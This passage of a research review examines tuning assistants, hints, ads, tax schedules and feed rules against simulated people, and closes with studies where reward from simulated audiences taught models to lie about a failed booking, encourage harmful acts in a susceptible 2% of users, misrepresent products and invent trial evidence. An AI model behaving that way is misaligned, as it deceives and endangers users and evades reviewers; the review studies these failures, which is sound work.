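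Testing on an unfamiliar simulator revealed overfitting to the training simulator, but it still overstated the progress. In this test, the assistant trained on role-playing scored about 12 points higher than the untrained one, while people saw no difference between them. This may be because the same two models that supplied the training rewards also judged these conversations, so changing the simulator could not reveal overfitting to the judges.

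*MIMESIS* (2026) tests its trained agents on a panel of nine simulated users, but it does not test whether the results transfer to real people. It also warns that simulators from different model families may share biases. For example, if every simulator on a panel is too patient, an assistant that wears out real users' patience will pass with all of them.

### A role-playing simulator that helped

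An earlier experiment found a clear benefit from training on role-played users. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B to ask useful questions instead of answering vague requests immediately, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. For each possible reply, the software simulated the next few turns of the conversation and scored the result. The score combined task success, a penalty for length and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

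The researchers then asked 201 crowdworkers to write documents with an assistant's help. Those who used the trained assistant were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used assistants without this training.

Suh and colleagues copied their role-playing prompt from Wu and colleagues' study and followed its procedure for testing on people, so the prompt alone can't explain why their result was so different. The scoring might explain it, because Wu and colleagues measured task success by comparing the finished document with a real article or checking whether code passed its tests, and a simulated user's politeness has little influence on either. Asking a question before starting work is also a simple habit that could help real people even if the simulated user was a poor imitation of them. But the two studies also used different assistants and different models as users,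 and nobody has varied these one at a time.

*CollabBench* (2026) also reports a benefit. People completed a shared task in fewer steps with an assistant trained on varied simulated partners than with the original model, and they rated the trained assistant higher. Only 15 people took part, so the study adds little evidence. Wu and colleagues' result shows that training on role-played users can work, but Suh and colleagues' result shows that a large gain in simulation does not guarantee a gain with real people.

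### Explanations that help people decide

In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tuned hints to help more readers judge correctly whether a person or an AI had written a short social media post. Each post came with a few hints, which began with "Look for" and pointed out features of the text without giving a verdict.

The human-written posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT, and GPT-5.4 wrote an AI version of each. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers who saw hints by GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini. These hints were nearly useless, and readers were right 51.3% of the time. They then used the decisions to train a simulator made up of five small neural networks. The networks took another model's internal representation of a post and its hints and predicted how likely a reader was to answer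 "AI". The researchers then tuned Qwen 3.6, a 27-billion-parameter model, to write hints for which the simulator predicted a high chance of a correct answer.

For comparison, they repeated the procedure with a language model in place of the volunteers, training a second simulator on the same number of decisions. They tuned other versions to produce hints that people said they preferred, or hints that went with correct verdicts by the model itself. In the final experiment, 1,277 new people judged posts not used in the tuning. The percentages below are adjusted for differences between readers and between posts.

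| Hints | Correct answers | Correct on AI-written posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | 45.4% |
| Untuned | 51.2% | 42.4% |
| Untuned, with examples of good and bad hints in the prompt | 53.1% | 42.6% |
| Tuned to people's preferences | 54.0% | 44.9% |
| Tuned to the model's own correctness | 54.7% | 48.2% |
| Tuned on language-model stand-ins | 55.2% | 48.3% |
| Tuned on the simulator trained on human decisions | 63.8% | 60.8% |

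Tuning on the stand-ins improved on untuned hints by 4 points, about a third of the gain from the human-trained simulator. The gain was probably smaller because the stand-ins were much better at the task than people. With the original hints, they answered correctly 76.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% for people. Shu and colleagues suggest that the language model could already recognise AI-written text.

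The original hints often misled people. For an AI-written post about a new job, a hint might point to informal, emotional words such as "pumped" and "nervous", which most readers would take as signs of a human author. In the first round, people judged AI-written posts correctly 37.3% of the time when the hint pointed toward a human author and 65.3% of the time when it pointed toward an AI. Readers who can recognise AI writing without help are less likely to be fooled by a bad hint, so a simulator built from such readers will tend to underestimate the harm bad hints do. After tuning on human decisions, 81.4% of the hints for AI-written posts pointed toward an AI, compared with less than 40% for every other version.

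The hints tuned to people's preferences illustrate the second kind of failure in the opening section, in which people approve of something that doesn't serve them. Shu and colleagues trained this version on 18,891 choices that real people made between pairs of hints. People preferred its hints to untuned ones 62.2% of the time, but readers who used them did no better than those with hints tuned on the stand-ins. The real human data added little because it recorded people's preferences rather than whether the hints helped them.

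Shu and colleagues also checked whether their human-trained simulator was still accurate on hints it had not seen in training. They used it to predict how often readers would answer "human" for four sets of tuned hints, separately for human-written and AI-written posts. Across the eight combinations, its predictions were off by 4.5 points on average.

That average hides the most important error, which is that the simulator overestimated only the hints tuned against it. It predicted that readers would be right 71.2% of the time with those hints, but they were right 63.7% of the time. Its prediction for hints tuned on the stand-ins matched the result, at 55.1%, and its predictions for hints tuned to people's preferences and to the model's own correctness were 3 and 6 points too low, respectively. The optimizer's curse predicts this pattern. If the simulator's prediction for untuned hints was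 about 51%, in line with the decisions it had learned from, tuning against it raised predicted accuracy by 20 points and actual accuracy by about 12, so roughly three fifths of the predicted gain carried over to real readers.

The method also worked on a second task, in which people read a short speech from the US Congress and guessed the speaker's party. Accuracy was 50.7% without hints, 51.2% with prompted ones and 61.7% with hints tuned on a simulator of human decisions.

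The tuned hints may have worked largely by passing on the model's opinion, which readers followed, without making them better judges of writing. The model, Qwen 3.6, could identify AI-written posts by itself with 85.6% accuracy after training for that purpose. The groups may also have differed in ways that random assignment would normally prevent, because the volunteers came from a public website and could stop whenever they liked, and the researchers did not run all seven conditions at the same time.

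### Advertisements and headlines

The largest test of tuned messages took place on Facebook. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Meta tool that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. They collected past advertisements for which the advertiser had tried several texts with the same image and audience, and trained a reward model to predict which text would get more clicks per view. They then tuned a 7-billion-parameter language model, AdLlama, to write texts that the reward model scored highly. The tuned model tended to write overly long texts, so they added a length penalty.

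For ten weeks in 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an earlier model trained only to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama got 6.7% more clicks per view, for example about 320 clicks per 10,000 views instead of 300. If the two models were equally good, a difference at least this large would appear by chance about 3% of the time, so the evidence is reasonable but not overwhelming. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their texts, which gave Facebook's system more to choose from and may account for part of the gain.

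This is good evidence that a message tuned on a model of the public can do better with the real public. But the model was trained on clicks from real Facebook users and involved no personas. Clicks are also a proxy for sales, which are usually what advertisers want. Jiang and colleagues used them because purchases are too rare to measure well.

There is no comparable field test of messages tuned on role-played people. The closest is a study by Doudkin and colleagues, in which almost none of the strategies chosen using simulations reliably influenced real people.

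One possible reason personas might do worse than clicks as a guide is that they predict readers' choices less accurately. In *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, Jung and An (2026) used records from the news site Upworthy, which had shown randomly chosen readers different headlines for the same article. They took 2,892 pairs of headlines with clearly different results. An 8-billion-parameter model, prompted to say which headline it would click on as a reader, picked the real winner 53.7% of the time. After training on earlier click records, the same model was right 86.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a far more capable model, was right 72.1% of the time without such training.

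The prompted 8-billion-parameter model favored headlines phrased as questions, although real readers clicked on these less. Someone who used it to choose among thousands of headlines would probably end up with many questions. Nobody has tried this, and Jung and An also leave open how well their click-trained model would work as a target for optimization. Training on behavior did not always help. For news clicks, it only matched prompting when both models were given the reader's earlier clicks, and no model given only text could predict much about how long people would watch a video.

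### How hard these studies pushed

None of these studies found that tuning on simulated people made the result worse for real ones, but this is limited reassurance because none of them optimized very hard. Suh and colleagues, Shu and colleagues, and Jiang and colleagues all penalized the tuned model for moving far from its starting point. Suh and colleagues also stopped training when the score leveled off, and Shu and colleagues made only three passes through about 1,100 posts. No study tested the same system on people at several stages of training. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, true value rose before it fell, and a single test on people can't show whether a system has passed the peak.

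The fine-tuned simulators could also become less realistic as the assistant's training continues. Suh and colleagues warn that theirs learned from records of how people respond to older assistants. As the new assistant changes, it can lead conversations beyond what those records cover. The simulated user may then stop behaving like a person, and the assistant may learn to exploit the difference. Their assistant was also small, and a more capable one might find such weaknesses sooner.

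These results don't extend directly to public policy. An assistant deals with one person at a time, and its developers can correct it quickly. A tax or congestion charge applies to everyone at once, so it matters a great deal whether the simulated population has the right mix of people and whether their answers are accurate within each group. No study here tested either. The best results also depended on thousands of records of people responding to the same kind of thing the researchers were tuning. Facebook has such records for advertisements, and Shu and colleagues could collect them for hints in four months. A council planning a congestion charge has perhaps a few dozen earlier charges to learn from, all in other cities.

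## Taxes and platform rules chosen inside a simulation

The assistants, hints and advertisements in the previous section all eventually reached real people. Two other research systems tune rules that would apply to a whole society, but test them only in simulation. The LLM Economist searches for income-tax rates, and PolicySim searches for rules about which posts a social network shows to whom.

### A planner and a hundred taxpayers

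*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy of 100 workers. Each worker has a fixed skill level, which determines their hourly wage. The researchers drew the skill levels so that incomes would match an American census survey if everyone worked 40 hours a week. Llama 3.1, a small language model with 8 billion parameters, chooses each worker's weekly hours, from 0 to 100. The same model also acts as a planner that sets the tax rate in each of the seven federal income brackets. All the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

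A simulated tax year has 128 steps, which gives workers time to adjust their hours. At the start of each year, the planner can move each rate by up to 20 points. Its prompt lists earlier schedules with their scores and includes an instruction to try different rates before settling on the best. This is the optimization loop from the opening section, with a tax schedule as the candidate.

Two formulas define success. If y is a worker's income after tax and l is hours worked, the worker's utility is

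(y^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η) − ψl^δ − φ (only if dissatisfied).

The first term is the value of money, and η makes each extra dollar worth less than the one before. The second is the burden of work, which grows with hours. The last is a fixed penalty for a worker who is unhappy with the taxes. The planner's score, called social welfare, is the sum of each worker's utility divided by their pre-tax income, so poorer workers count for more.

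Much of the simulated behavior follows from these formulas rather than from anything the model has learned about people.

| Part of the simulation | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Earnings per hour | Census data |
| Trade-off between money and free time | Formula |
| Changes in hours | The model, with hints from the software |
| Attitudes to tax | Personas that a language model wrote |
| Whether a worker is satisfied | The model |
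| Cost of being dissatisfied | A fixed penalty in the formula |

The hints are quite direct. One sample prompt includes the statement that cutting hours lowered utility, so hours are too low and must go up. A simulated worker that follows such hints is solving the researchers' equation by trial and error, so its choices are weak evidence of how a real nurse or plumber would respond to a higher tax.

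Satisfaction, however, comes from the model. One persona is a 32-year-old entrepreneur who feels that higher taxes punish success. The model calculated that, at an income of about $180,000, the entrepreneur kept 68% of the next dollar, above a "target" of 65%, and paid about 22% of income in tax overall, below a "threshold" of 25%, so it marked the entrepreneur as satisfied. The model generated both the target and the threshold, neither of which appears in the published persona, and the planner earned a higher score for meeting them.

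These invented thresholds can change the score greatly. Karten and colleagues set the penalty so that a tax rate one bracket away from what suits a worker halves that worker's utility. If a new schedule turned every worker from dissatisfied to satisfied, measured welfare would roughly double even if nobody's hours or income changed. The final schedule removed almost the whole penalty for one worker the researchers traced through the simulation.

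The welfare formula would be risky to optimize even if the simulated workers were perfectly realistic. Suppose a tax change leads someone to work much less, so that their income before tax halves and their utility falls by a third. Their contribution to the score rises to (2/3)/(1/2), or about 1.33, times its previous value, and the planner gains points for making them worse off. Incomes before tax stayed stable in the published run, so this loophole probably did not produce the results, but a harder search might find it.

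### Ninety percent of which optimum?

Karten and colleagues report that their planner reached 90% of the optimal social welfare. Their benchmark takes its name from the economist Emmanuel Saez, whose formula gives the best tax rate on the next dollar at a given income as

(1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e).

G is how much society values an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with an extra dollar for the average person. The number a describes how quickly incomes thin out toward the top. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly people's incomes respond when they keep more of each extra dollar. If G is 0 and a is 2, the tax rate is 67% when e is 0.25 and 50% when e is 0.5. Economists usually estimate e from how real taxpayers responded to earlier reforms.

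Karten and colleagues point out that the elasticity changes when tax rates change, so a single calculation is not enough. With seven brackets, instead of using the formula, they adjusted the planner's own rates up and down and kept the schedule that scored highest with the same simulated workers. They label this schedule Saez. It scored 114% above the actual federal rates, while the planner's scored 93% above them. The planner's score was therefore 90% of the Saez score (1.93/2.14), which matches the headline figure.

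The "optimum" is therefore a refined version of the planner's own answer. A very different schedule might score much higher, but a search that starts from the planner's answer would miss it. In a simpler version with three brackets and no satisfaction penalty, the researchers did apply Saez's formula, but they estimated the elasticity from the simulated workers and again started from the planner's solution. The Saez schedule outscored the planner's there too, although the paper's abstract describes the planner as improving on Saez.

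### A social network tuned on simulated users

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used more human data to build the agents in *PolicySim*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on posts that politically active users of Twitter (now X) had written by 2020. They trained it first to reproduce what each user had done, then to prefer the user's real response over responses the untrained model had generated. They used Weibo, a Chinese platform, only to test whether the trained agents still seemed realistic elsewhere, with a language model as the judge.

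The rules are tuned by a *contextual bandit*, an algorithm that tries options, receives a reward for each and learns which ones give high rewards in which circumstances. An option might be to show a certain post to a certain user, or to let a user's posts through with a certain probability. One small neural network predicts the reward of each option. A second predicts the first one's error, so that the algorithm also tries options whose reward it may have underestimated.

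In one experiment the goal was to get people with opposing views on abortion to interact without abusing each other. The reward for showing someone a post was higher if its author held a different view, if the reader engaged with the post, and if the reply was not toxic. A language model rated each user's stance from −1 to 1, where positive numbers mean support for anti-abortion laws.

| How the simulation chose posts | Interactions across opposing views | Toxicity | Average stance |
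|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 4% | 0.056 | 0.01 |
| A standard bandit | 50% | 0.063 | 0.03 |
| PolicySim's bandit | 56% | 0.039 | 0.38 |

PolicySim did well by its own measure, but the last column is alarming because a rule meant to encourage conversation also moved average opinion on abortion by more than a third of a point on a two-point scale. The reward contains no term for average opinion, so shifting it carried no penalty. The standard bandit produced nearly as much conversation with hardly any shift. The spread of stances rose slightly, from 0.47 to 0.48, although Huang and colleagues describe it as smaller and cite this as a sign of more diverse views. A smaller spread would have meant less diversity.

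In a second experiment, a fifth of the users started out posting a false claim about gun registration. Without tuning, 40% of users ended up misinformed, compared with 24% when the bandit controlled whose posts got through.

All of these results come from the simulation, and no real user of X or Weibo saw a feed tuned by the bandit. The evidence that the agents behave like people is also modest. The trained agents chose the same type of action as the real user 66% of the time, compared with 61% for the same model without training, and these figures varied widely. To test how opinion moves, the researchers fed the agents news about the 2022 Supreme Court ruling that ended the national right to abortion. Average stance fell and then rose, which they describe as "mirroring the expected public opinion trajectory", but they did not compare it with polls. The underlying model came out in 2024,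 so its training data could have included reports of how people reacted.

### Choosing and judging in the same simulation

Both projects pick a rule by its simulated value and then report that same value as the result. This is circular, because the optimizer's curse and any quirk of the simulated people that helped the rule win also inflate its reported value. Shu and colleagues could measure how much their simulator overestimated the hints tuned against it only because real readers then used those hints. Nobody has a comparable figure for a tax schedule or a feed.

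The comparison with existing rules has the same weakness. Congress set federal tax rates through decades of bargaining, with many aims that the welfare formula leaves out. The planner's rates were optimized only to score well on that formula with those simulated workers, so they should outscore the federal rates by a wide margin whether or not they would benefit real people.

Karten and colleagues show that their simulated incomes closely match the census, but they supplied those incomes as inputs. The simulated workers' response to a tax change still needs checking, just as a simulator of voters can match current opinion and still wrongly predict the effect of every leaflet. A researcher could simulate a past tax reform and compare the resulting change in incomes with tax records. An obscure reform would be best, because the model is less likely to have seen its results in training.

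The obvious way for a platform to check a new feed is an A/B test, which shows it to a small random group of users. Huang and colleagues present PolicySim as an alternative because an A/B test reveals harm only after real people have suffered it. That is a good reason to simulate first and drop the worst ideas, but the remaining ideas still need a small, closely watched trial, because only a trial measures their effects on real users.

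### When people adapt to the new rules

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that past behavior is an unreliable guide to the effects of a new policy, because people adapt to the rules they live under. If a city charges drivers £5 to enter the center between seven and ten each morning, some will arrive before seven to avoid the charge. The city will then raise less than the £50,000 a day it would expect from the 10,000 cars that entered during those hours before the charge. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies fairly strongly to language models, which learned from text that people wrote under the old rules.

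Karten and colleagues say that simulated elections reduce the problem "by allowing the institutional rule set itself to evolve with the economy". At the end of each tax year, the workers vote to keep the planner or replace it with a challenger. The politicians write platforms, and one platform included a research rebate for founders while "sounding fair to the median voter".

Voting changes who sets the tax rates, but the workers still respond through the same model, personas and utility formula whoever wins, so it does not address Lucas's concern. Frequent changes of planner may even make the problem worse, because the simulation then has to predict behavior under more rules that nobody has lived under.

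Another part of the design partly answers Lucas, because the workers choose their hours afresh after each tax change instead of repeating a past pattern. Economists often respond to Lucas by modeling what people want and letting their behavior follow from it. But this works only if the formula captures what real people want and can do. The simulated entrepreneur can adjust only hours, while a real one might take income as dividends, move to another state or hire a lobbyist. Someone who has paid a high rate for ten years may also stop minding it, which would make a threshold of 25% out of date.

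Karten and colleagues also write that voting stabilizes long-run outcomes, but this is hard to reconcile with their results. In the election run with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped under good tax schedules and drifted under bad ones. In a run with three workers, two of them kept electing each other and the third ended up about 25% worse off. The researchers call this a textbook "tyranny of the masses". The model may have reproduced the pattern from textbooks, which were presumably in its training data.

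PolicySim has the same problem. Its agents learned from people using Twitter's feed as it was in 2020. If a platform started rewarding conversation between opponents, some users would soon work out how to benefit, perhaps by pretending to disagree.

### What a simulated society would have to get right

Most simulated societies have not been seriously tested against real ones. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies of interacting language-model agents. Validation was mainly subjective in 22 of them, such as asking people whether the behavior looked believable, and entirely subjective in 15. Some researchers had a language model judge the agents, which makes the validation more circular because the agents are language models too. About half of the studies included an objective comparison with something outside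 the model, which is an improvement on older simulations.

Larooij and Törnberg argue that a test must match the purpose of the simulation. To study a feed, researchers need to know whether the agents resemble people in how they share posts, form ties and react to what they see. Showing that the agents write like real users doesn't help much. PolicySim's check on types of action comes closer to this than its checks on writing style, but the bandit depends on how behavior changes when the feed changes. One study in the review gives reason to doubt such reactions, because it found that early likes and dislikes on a simulated Reddit swayed agents more than they sway people.

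A simulated society can also give wrong results because its agents are too alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 21 studies and found that fewer than half checked whether the agents varied as much as people do. Most of those that checked found that the agents varied less. In a simulated poll, this lack of variety mainly distorts the spread of answers, but when agents influence one another, it can reverse the outcome.

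Suppose 100 residents are angry about a congestion charge, and each will join a protest once enough others have. One would protest alone, another would join one person, another would join two, and so on up to 99. The first protester brings out the second, who brings out the third, until all 100 are protesting. If a simulation replaces them with 100 average residents, each of whom waits for 50 others, nobody protests. A council relying on this simulation would have the average right but would not expect a protest. Some outcomes are less sensitive to differences between individuals. Residential segregation, for example, can emerge even when all the agents follow the same rule.

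Adding agents does not fix this. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) reports highly reproducible results at that scale but recommends treating them as hypotheses to test on people.

Other results depend on decisions that look like programming details. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* argues that the order in which agents act, the rules for how they interact, what each agent sees and what it knows at the start can all dominate the outcome. For example, a programmer who announces a new tax by adding it to every agent's prompt is assuming that the whole country hears about it at once, when in reality many people would find out later from their payslips.

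In the LLM Economist, the planner's performance depended on settings that had nothing to do with taxpayers or their preferences. It reached 90% of the benchmark with 128 steps in a tax year, but only 65% with 16. In another test, removing the instruction to settle on a good schedule cut the figure from 85% to 63%.

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, in *Too human to model*, illustrate such decisions with a thought experiment about how a new product spreads. The classic model uses two numbers, one for the influence of advertising and one for that of friends. In the version with language models, an enthusiast called Novy talks to a skeptic called Stony, and each simulated step represents a year. The modeler must decide whether one chat can stand for a year of conversations, how many turns it may last and whether the two may go off topic. If the modeler keeps them on topic and requires a decision after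 ten turns, the result depends partly on those rules.

*AI Agents Alone* recommends writing these choices down, changing them one at a time and reporting how far the conclusions move. It considers the objection that explicit rules would bring back the rigidity of older simulations, but argues that leaving the rules out only hides the assumptions in prompts and software. That seems right. If the best-performing tax schedule changes when the simulated year has 64 steps instead of 128, nobody should adopt it based on the simulation alone.

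### What officials asked for

The university emergency team that worked with Li and colleagues insisted on a simulation they could check. The first prototype had 100 agents reacting online to a lockdown announcement. The officials cared about misinformation but doubted that anyone could validate the simulation, since much of the real discussion happens in private channels or overseas. They preferred to simulate the graduation ceremony, which they can observe every year.

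Watching the real event showed that the simulation had wrongly left out family and friends, who made up more than half of the people there. The worst crowding occurred near their seats as students went to find them. After the researchers added families, the officials judged that an ordinary exit in the simulation took the 20 minutes or so they knew from experience, and they became willing to consider emergencies.

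The team then compared a few options. Moving the volunteers around made little difference, while opening an unused exit reduced by 23% the time it took 80% of the crowd to leave. The officials sent the exit proposal to a feasibility review. Meanwhile, they changed how they train volunteers and wrote separate procedures for different kinds of emergency.

This is a far more careful use of simulation than an automated search. But the officials' trust in the simulation was based on a calm crowd, and they extended that trust to bomb threats, when frightened people may behave quite differently. Li and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not test whether the changes made anyone safer.

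They suggest that such simulations are most worthwhile where officials can observe a recurring event, control the relevant decisions and discuss the results in practical terms. They think online misinformation, one of the two problems PolicySim tries to address, often doesn't meet these conditions. Income tax comes closer to meeting the first, since people file returns every year, but someone would have to compare the simulated results with the real ones.

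### Who bears the errors

Choosing a policy for its simulated approval tends to put the burden on people whose objections the simulator underestimates. In a hypothetical city, 20% of residents work nights and drive because no buses run then. In the simulation, 60% of these night workers accept any charge, which is more than would accept it in reality. Plan X applies the charge only at night, while plan Y charges everyone a little.

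| Support for the charge | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Other residents, simulated and real | 65% | 58% |
| Night workers, simulated | 60% | 60% |
| Night workers, real | 20% | 55% |
| Whole city, simulated | 64% | 58.4% |
| Whole city, real | 56% | 57.4% |

The search picks plan X, although plan Y is more popular in reality and far fairer to the night workers. This can happen without anyone wishing them harm. Shifting the burden to them raised the score because the simulation did not reproduce their objections. The same could easily happen with a real policy, since silicon samples are often least accurate for poorer and less educated people.

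In the LLM Economist, the simulated workers' personas help determine which of them are dissatisfied. A language model wrote the personas from demographic facts, and it made the teacher believe that the wealthy should pay more and the restaurant owner want lower taxes on small businesses. The simulated teachers then stayed satisfied across a wide range of working hours, while the entrepreneurs became dissatisfied beyond 50 hours a week. A planner that serves such workers is responding to stereotypes about occupations, and real teachers who dislike their tax bill have no influence on it.

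Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, propose three conditions for the use of such simulations.

1. Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalized groups as neutral technical findings. Developers should check them against what the communities themselves report, because official records may reflect past discrimination.
2. Nobody should simulate a population without its participation. The people affected should help to choose the scenarios and the measures of success, and should be able to contest the interpretation before it shapes a recommendation.
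3. Nobody should simulate without accountability. The record should name who made each important choice, someone other than the client should validate the results, and people whom the policy harms should have a way to challenge it.

Accuracy alone would not satisfy them. They give the example of an accurate simulation of immigrants, which could help a government design better housing and health services, or find the most effective strategy for deporting people.

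The first condition needs to be stricter when a search is involved. Luo and colleagues say that developers who can't validate a simulation for some group should leave that group out and state this prominently. In the invented city, leaving out the night workers gives plan X a score of 65% and plan Y a score of 58%, so the search still picks plan X, which hurts those workers. A warning in the report would not change the search's choice. The city would have to rule out plans that put new costs on the missing group, or ask its members directly.

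A defender of simulation can reply that ordinary consultation misses people too. Night workers are unlikely to come to a public meeting at seven in the evening, and officials may not think of them at all. One member of the emergency team complained that the team's usual planning exercises involve "a kind of blank human", with everyone behaving the same way. A simulation with no wheelchair users prompted a colleague to ask about ramps.

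The reply is a good argument for using simulations to look for people whom a plan has overlooked, but a weaker one for counting their simulated approval. When nobody from the night shift comes to a meeting, their absence is at least visible, and a worker who hears about the plan later can still object. A simulation replaces the missing workers with simulated ones who approve, and an optimizer then searches for the plan that most exploits that approval.

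## Deception learned from simulated audiences

Real people, like simulated ones, may approve of a message that misleads them. This is the second kind of failure described in the opening section. Developers seldom ask for such messages, but several experiments have tested whether models learn to produce them when training rewards only the audience's reaction.

### Finding the users who can be misled

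Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small chatbot, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the user wanted to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. Simulated users tended to give the chatbot bad ratings when it mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often told them the booking had gone through.

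In another setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most of the simulated users rated sound advice highly. The other 2%, whose profiles implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist, rated encouragement highly. The chatbot learned to encourage this 2% while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Reviewers checking a random sample of conversations would mostly see good behavior, and the chatbot's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were the same as before training.

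The safeguards partly backfired. When a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about the ticket but learned to talk users out of booking. For example, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Adding ordinary safety training improved the test scores but did little to change the behavior.

The study shows that training can lead a model to identify a small group of susceptible users and treat them differently without anyone intending it. It can't show how many real people would reward such advice, because all the users were simulated and the researchers made 2% of them susceptible by design.

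### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested messages instead of chatbots. The title is their term for competitive success that comes with a loss of honesty and safety. Two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to stay faithful to the source.

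The model being trained wrote competing versions of each message, and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o-mini simulated all 20 from short biographies of film characters. One published example is Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*, who has to get back to her aunt and uncle.

The researchers trained each model in two ways. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model learned to imitate the version that most of the audience chose, along with the reasoning it had generated before writing that version. *Text feedback* added a second task, predicting what each simulated person thought of the competing versions. Both methods made only one pass through the training data, so they applied little optimization pressure.

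GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, politicians or articles for five problems. The table shows the share of messages it flagged.

| Problem | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | Qwen, text feedback | Llama, untrained | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
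| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Populist language (elections) | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts (social media) | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

El and Zou report an increase in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The exception is Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell by 29% with text feedback.

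Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation by 57%, but only from 9 flagged pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The judge was also inconsistent, flagging 7 of the untrained model's pitches on one pass and 10 on another. The increase in Qwen's disinformation on social media is much clearer, from 17 posts to 49.

The labels are also broader than they sound. The judge counted a message as disinformation if it contained any number not in the source. This rule catches a post that put the death toll of a bombing at 80 when the article said at least 78, but it misses false claims without numbers. The test for populism looked for charged phrases such as "take back", which some readers may dislike but do not necessarily deceive anyone.

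The paper's abstract pairs gains and harms from different training runs for sales and elections. It reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning, where misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The 14.0% comes from Llama with text feedback, where sales rose by 5.9 points. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism. The vote share gain comes from Llama with text feedback, while both harms come from Qwen with rejection fine-tuning, where vote share rose by only 2.4 points. The social media figures all come from one run.

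The "increase in sales" refers to how often the trained model's pitch was chosen over the untrained model's, not to growth in sales. The trained model's pitch won 56.3% of these simulated choices, 6.3 points more than an even split.

The general pattern still holds when the figures are matched correctly, but the evidence that models gain sales by becoming less honest is weaker. The largest relative rise in misrepresentation, Qwen's 57%, was small in absolute terms and came with a sales gain of only 0.08 points.

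The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with personas described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models won about as many choices as before, or more, and misrepresentation and populism still rose. But on average, disinformation in elections did not change and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly.

### Real shoppers chose the tuned pitches

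El and Zou also tested one of the trained models on people. They showed 38 respondents pairs of pitches for 49 products, one written by the untrained Llama and one by Llama trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). The simulated shoppers had chosen it 55.9% of the time, so the whole gain transferred to people, unlike the gain from training Suh and colleagues' assistant on role-play.

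The evidence is somewhat weaker than the reported p-value of 0.00016 suggests. That calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, although each person made about 24 of them and about 19 people judged each pair.

The test does not show that people rewarded the false claims. At the rate in the table, only one or two of the 49 tuned pitches would have contained a flagged misrepresentation. Even if every respondent shown such a pitch had chosen it, the tuned model's share would have risen by about one percentage point. Most of the six-point advantage must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. Respondents also saw the two pitches without the product listing, so they could not check for invented details. One tuned pitch described a watch case as silicone when the listing gave no material.

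A direct test would be to remove only the false claim from a winning pitch and see whether people still preferred it. El and Zou did not do this, and they did not test the election messages or social media posts on people at all.

### A prosecutor who invents evidence

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) describes an experiment that applied stronger optimization pressure and made fabrication easier to identify. It used 1,221 criminal trials from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. A small model (4 or 8 billion parameters) played the prosecutor and received a fixed list of evidence. A larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played a juror. The prosecutor made three arguments, and its reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of guilt.

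After 100 training steps, the smaller prosecutor could raise a stubborn juror's belief by 86 points from a starting level of 10%, compared with 49 points before training. With stubborn jurors, the number of invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. In one theft case, the trained model cited a handwritten note and "a public-house surveillance video", neither of which was in the evidence. Almost every trial with a stubborn juror contained at least one invented claim, compared with 73% of trials after training with a neutral juror. The trained models also made up more facts in two new settings, persuading buyers to view a house and giving advice on nutrition.

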